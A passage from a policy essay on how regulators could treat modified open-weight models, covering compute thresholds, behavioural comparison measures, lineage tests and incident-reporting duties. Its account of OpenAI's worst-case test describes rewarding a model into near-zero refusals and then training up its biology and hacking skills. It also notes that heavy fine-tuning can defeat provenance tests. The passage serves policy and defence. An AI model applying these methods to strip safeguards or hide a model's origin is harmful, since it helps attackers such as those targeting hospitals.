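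A third technique, model expansion, adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version. In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed, this took 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. To account for these savings, they would lower the EU's threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 FLOP to be more cautious.

For an outsider modifying someone else's model, though, expansion can make the one-third threshold easier to reach. If the modifier doubles the number of parameters and trains all of them, each token costs twice as much. The condition becomes

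6 × 2N × D_new > (6 × N × D_original) / 3

so the modifier crosses the line with a sixth as many tokens as the original developer used, where a modifier who kept the original size would need a third.

The last technique leaves the weights unchanged and uses more compute each time the model runs, for example by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about 100 times more training. For mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more compute per request could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

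Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra computation a model uses to answer requests into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the model's total. This could work for a closed model, whose developer decides how much computation each request receives. For an open-weight model, each user decides, and the developer may never know. They expect the expense to discourage companies from relying on extra computation, but cost is less of an obstacle for a criminal who wants to break into one hospital than for a company serving millions of customers.

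### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

A regulator could instead compare what the model does before and after the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues developed this idea in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study does not represent the Commission's position, but it is part of a collection that informed the guidelines on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission (2025), though the guidelines still rely on compute.

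The method that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer gives each model a capability profile, a set of scores in four broad areas. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists them as attention and scanning, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Testers label each question by how demanding it is and find the level at which the model starts to fail. They then add up the differences between the original model's scores and the altered model's:

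d = |change in score 1| + |change in score 2| + |change in score 3| + |change in score 4|

A modified model would count as new if d exceeded some limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers.

This measure would help when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose company A raises a model's reasoning score by 0.4, and company B then raises it by another 0.3 and raises comprehension by 0.2. A's change is 0.4, B's is 0.5, and the total distance from the original model to B's is 0.9. B could measure that distance by testing the original model and its own, without knowing how much compute A used. The two changes add up to the total only if B's doesn't reverse any of A's, and regulators would still have to decide whether B is responsible for the whole change.

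Capability profiles are much less useful for finding dangerous changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues say the method suits regulators who care about broad changes in behaviour, and would not flag a model that had improved at only a few tasks. A model that had learned about one class of pathogens might have almost the same profile as before. So might a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, because its abilities would be unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, which could cover refusals, but leave that for later work.

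Their other method compares the two models' answers to individual questions. It uses a score called CAPA, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 9%, and would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or 3%. Expected agreement is therefore 52%. If the models actually agree on 88% of the questions, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.75. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show. The full version also uses the probability each model gives each option, which a tester can get directly from an open-weight model.

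Because the result depends heavily on the questions, CAPA could use questions about biological threats to detect a narrow change that a capability profile would miss. But neither measure shows whether a model has become more or less dangerous. A developer that made a model forget dangerous biology would also have produced a different model, and might acquire a provider's duties even though the change made the model safer.

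Testing also takes more work than counting operations. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect it to be "moderately burdensome". Modifiers would learn whether they were providers only after they had finished training, but the EU's notification rule can apply before a training run ends. The original developer cannot settle the matter in advance either. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can establish an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

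They suggest a cheaper approach, in which regulators would run experiments on the most common kinds of modification. For each kind, researchers would alter several models by different amounts and measure how much their capability profiles changed. If compute, data or cost predicted the change well, regulators could set a separate threshold for that kind of modification. These thresholds would have an empirical basis, which the one-third figure lacks. But the experiments would miss changes in dangerous abilities and refusals, as the capability profile does, unless the researchers measured those too.

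A modifier could run the same test of hacking or biological knowledge on the original model and the altered version, and report a large rise in the score. A reporting rule based on this comparison would not need to settle whether the altered version is a new model. O'Brien and colleagues found flaws in their multiple-choice questions, which shows that such a test needs careful design. Most small teams could not design one themselves, so an authority that wanted these reports would probably have to supply the test and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model to fail them.

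## Can a developer know about, or act on, copies it does not control?

Before publishing a model, the original developer can also fine-tune it as a hostile user would and compare its capabilities before and after. If such tests predict what other people will achieve with the weights, there is a good case for holding the developer responsible for small modifications it had no part in. A duty to report after release is harder to meet, because the developer has to hear about a dangerous copy, recognise the model as its own, and give an authority useful information about a copy it cannot delete.

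### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing time, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools to make the model as dangerous as they could.

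They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then tried to make it more capable in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

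They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The hacking scores barely changed, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, according to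 OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

In case 2, a small team spent far less and got a model that could attack hospitals. OpenAI's result makes that unlikely for gpt-oss-120b itself, at least with the techniques of 2025. But repeated attempts can partly make up for a lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if it made 367 attempts at each. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded code might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

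The test may also have underestimated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues had little specialist training data, gave the model only basic tools, and did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A later attacker could improve on all three. The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so those models may be more dangerous after fine-tuning than the comparison suggests.

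### Lighter tests in 2026

In August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its closed Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card*, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, describes no fine-tuning by a simulated attacker. Muse Glimmer scored below the open-weight Kimi K3 on all six chemistry and biology benchmarks Meta ran, by 11 points on virology troubleshooting but by less than two on laboratory protocols. Meta also ran tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, and rated the risk moderate or lower. It inferred its cyber rating from Muse Glimmer being broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, not from a separate test.

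A comparison like this shows that an attacker gains little from the new model over one that is already free to download, but not what the new model could do after hostile fine-tuning. If every developer compares its model with the last release, open-weight models could become very dangerous through small steps that each look unimportant. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

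The question became more pressing on 15 October 2026, when Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). In July 2026, Meta had reported that it could not rule out high-risk chemical, biological and cyber abilities in an earlier closed version before it added safeguards (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*). The open version builds on Muse Spark 1.2 and had extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Users can often undo such training cheaply, so it is weak evidence about what a determined user could get the model to do.

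### Does a test before release justify a duty afterwards?

OpenAI's study amounts to a prediction that an attacker with a seven-figure budget will not get gpt-oss-120b to High capability. If outsiders later did so for $5,000, OpenAI would know which of its conclusions was wrong. It could repeat the experiment, compare the result with its own unpublished attack versions, and check whether its closed models have the same weakness, all faster than most authorities could.

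That supports a duty to report findings that contradict the developer's own assessment, once the developer learns of them. The Code of Practice already has a similar provision for when signatories have to correct a Model Report. The developer would not have to foresee every modification.

However, a developer that never tested its model has made no prediction to contradict. A duty based only on contradicted predictions would therefore favour developers that made none, so lawmakers would have to require the test as well. A small company could probably afford to remove its model's refusals and test the result, but not to repeat OpenAI's whole study, so a government evaluator might have to do the more expensive part.

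### Counting the copies

No one knows how many altered copies of open-weight models exist, because only the public ones can be counted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including both originals and derivatives. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations, but only 18 were made directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of those 18 were only compressed versions, and just two had derivatives of their own. Most of the derivatives therefore came from modifiers who started with someone else's version.

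Laufer and colleagues reconstructed these families from information on the models' pages, such as a label naming the parent model. If an uploader leaves out the label, the model is missing from the family tree. About a third of the models had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its risks, and the cards tended to get shorter with each generation.

Derivatives also account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face downloads were of models made by supervised fine-tuning, and 16% were of models made by continued pre-training, which usually means further training on large amounts of text.

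The original developer sees even less of what happens after a download. About two weeks after release, Meta's *Muse Glimmer* page on Hugging Face showed a count of 521,000, apparently downloads. Some may be repeat downloads by the same people or by automated systems. The compressed model is less than 20 gigabytes and runs on a home computer without an internet connection, so Meta cannot see what anyone does with it.

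### Tracing a model's ancestry

If someone finds a dangerous model with no label, it may still be possible to work out where it came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to the models. The tester gives the suspected parent and the suspected child the same set of short random prompts and compares the next token that each predicts:

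similarity = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, especially if their developers used similar training data, so the tester sends the same prompts to several of them. The test identifies the suspected parent as the real one only if that model agrees with the child significantly more often than each unrelated model does.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 5 to 10 of every 100 matches the test reported were wrong (90% to 95% precision), and it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 real matches (80% to 90% recall). The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

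Precision could be much lower in a search of a whole repository, where most models are unrelated to the one in question. Suppose a test finds 85% of a model's derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models. If 1,000 of the 100,000 models in a repository are derivatives, the test flags 850 of them and 990 unrelated models, so more than half of its matches are wrong. This matters less to an investigator who has one suspicious model and a few possible parents.

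Heavy fine-tuning can remove the similarity that the test relies on. Nikolić and colleagues mainly evaluated the test on models whose makers were not trying to hide the models' origins. They left methods for countering deliberate disguise to later work, although someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to disguise a model.

Chains of modifications are even harder to trace. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to reconstruct whole family trees, but it assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree, which fails if even one copy in the middle of the chain is private, and that each altered model has exactly one parent, which fails if models were merged. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested its method on language models from Hugging Face only, and used the similarity between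 two models with the same parent as a stand-in for the similarity between a model and its grandparent. Neither paper therefore shows that its method can trace a model like the last one in case 4 if some of the earlier versions are missing.

All of these methods also require the model, or at least access to it. Police can test the model file if they seize the criminals' server after the hospital attack, but not if the only evidence is the hospitals' records of what happened on their networks.

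### Discovering an incident in an unseen copy

California's deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If the incident involves a copy outside its control, someone else will usually have to tell the developer that an AI model contributed to the harm and that the model came from the developer's weights.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Meta's Llama models to develop AI tools. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* reports that Meta called any such use unauthorised. It also mentions that the security company CrowdStrike suspected someone had used Llama 2 to hack a North American financial firm. Developers will often have no more than a suspicion like that. Even Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 in a commercial product became public only because a user noticed an identifier.

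According to a July 2025 analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to publish their procedures for monitoring incidents only "to the extent that" they controlled the model. The duty to report incidents had no such condition. A developer would not have had to monitor copies it did not control, but might have had to report incidents it learned about involving them.

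A duty to report what a developer learns can work for open weights, because a developer cannot search private computers but can read a message from a hospital, a security company or the police. If the duty began only at certainty, a developer could avoid reporting by not investigating. New York and Illinois reduce that problem by counting the reporting deadline from when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A developer could still ignore its messages, so the law would also need to require a public address for warnings and someone to read them. The Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to look for incidents in outside sources.

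### What a developer can still do

*Public Safety*, a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains that the usual protections for hosted models, such as screening the data users send, do not work reliably once the weights are widely available. Wallace and colleagues say they emphasized how much the model would add to existing dangers more than in earlier OpenAI releases because of the lack of "meaningful post-release interventions."

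The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. Developers would not have had to keep that ability, and the final Act does not include the disclosure. It would have had little value for open-weight models because it did not cover copies run by others. A developer could truthfully have said that it could shut down its own service, even if thousands of other copies would keep running.

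Withdrawing a model from official hosts has more effect when the model is hard to run. Muse Spark Open is available through Google, Amazon, Hugging Face and the cloud company Nebius, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. If these hosts removed it, many casual users would lose access, because running it at home takes two high-end Apple computers, but an organised criminal group could buy them. Withdrawing Muse Glimmer would have even less effect, because it can run on one home computer.

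A licence can help the developer find the companies it needs to warn. Muse Spark Open's terms require a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to notify Meta and sign a separate licence before selling access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Meta should therefore know who the larger hosts are, and could ask them to look for a particular kind of attack or stop offering the model. It might not know about smaller hosts or companies that use the model internally. Muse Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, has no such condition.

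A developer has to identify someone who breaks a licence before suing them, and lawsuits are slow. The original terms may also be dropped as people modify the model. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive with modification, sometimes in ways that depart from the original terms.

The developer can give defenders more practical help by reproducing the finding, estimating how much skill and money an attacker needs, and giving a government laboratory private access to its own attack version. Companies that use the model can then check which of their products are built on it. Nikolić and colleagues developed their ancestry test partly so that an organisation that hears of a problem in a base model can withdraw, retrain or strengthen the models derived from it. This protects companies that want to be safe, such as one whose fine-tuning has accidentally undone a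 safeguard, but it does not stop a criminal.

The developer also still controls its next release. TechCentral.ie reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta has said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Finding a dangerous capability in one open-weight model is a reason to delay releasing a stronger one, and other developers can also act on the finding if they hear about it.

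### Is a report useless without a recall?

A sceptic could argue that a report on an open-weight model has little practical effect. It doesn't remove the copies people already have, and the developer spends staff time confirming something that outsiders may already have published. If the authority can't order an effective recall, it has little reason to demand the information.

Many useful warnings concern things nobody can take back. Doctors report some infectious diseases that have no cure, because other people can still avoid catching them. An authority that learned a week before the attack that a free model could break into hospital networks could, without controlling the model, tell hospitals to close unnecessary remote connections, fix known flaws and check that their backups work. Wallace and colleagues themselves expect that future open releases will need investment in making society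 more resilient to biological and cyber threats, and the people doing that work need to know which threats to prepare for.

A report helps more when a defence exists and can be set up quickly. Hospitals can fix many software flaws within days. Preparing for a new biological threat can take months or years, although companies that make DNA to order may be able to change their screening sooner. If no defence is available, the report may do little more than inform decisions about the next release.

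A report also adds less information when the finding is already public, but the developer may still know things the finder does not. The developer may have got the same result with fewer resources, or found the same capability in a closed model it has not yet released.

A report loses much of its value with time. Once 60 patients have died in an attack, the hospitals already know about it, and the report mainly helps investigators and other likely targets. Yet under both the EU's incident rules and the state laws, the duty to report usually begins at that point.
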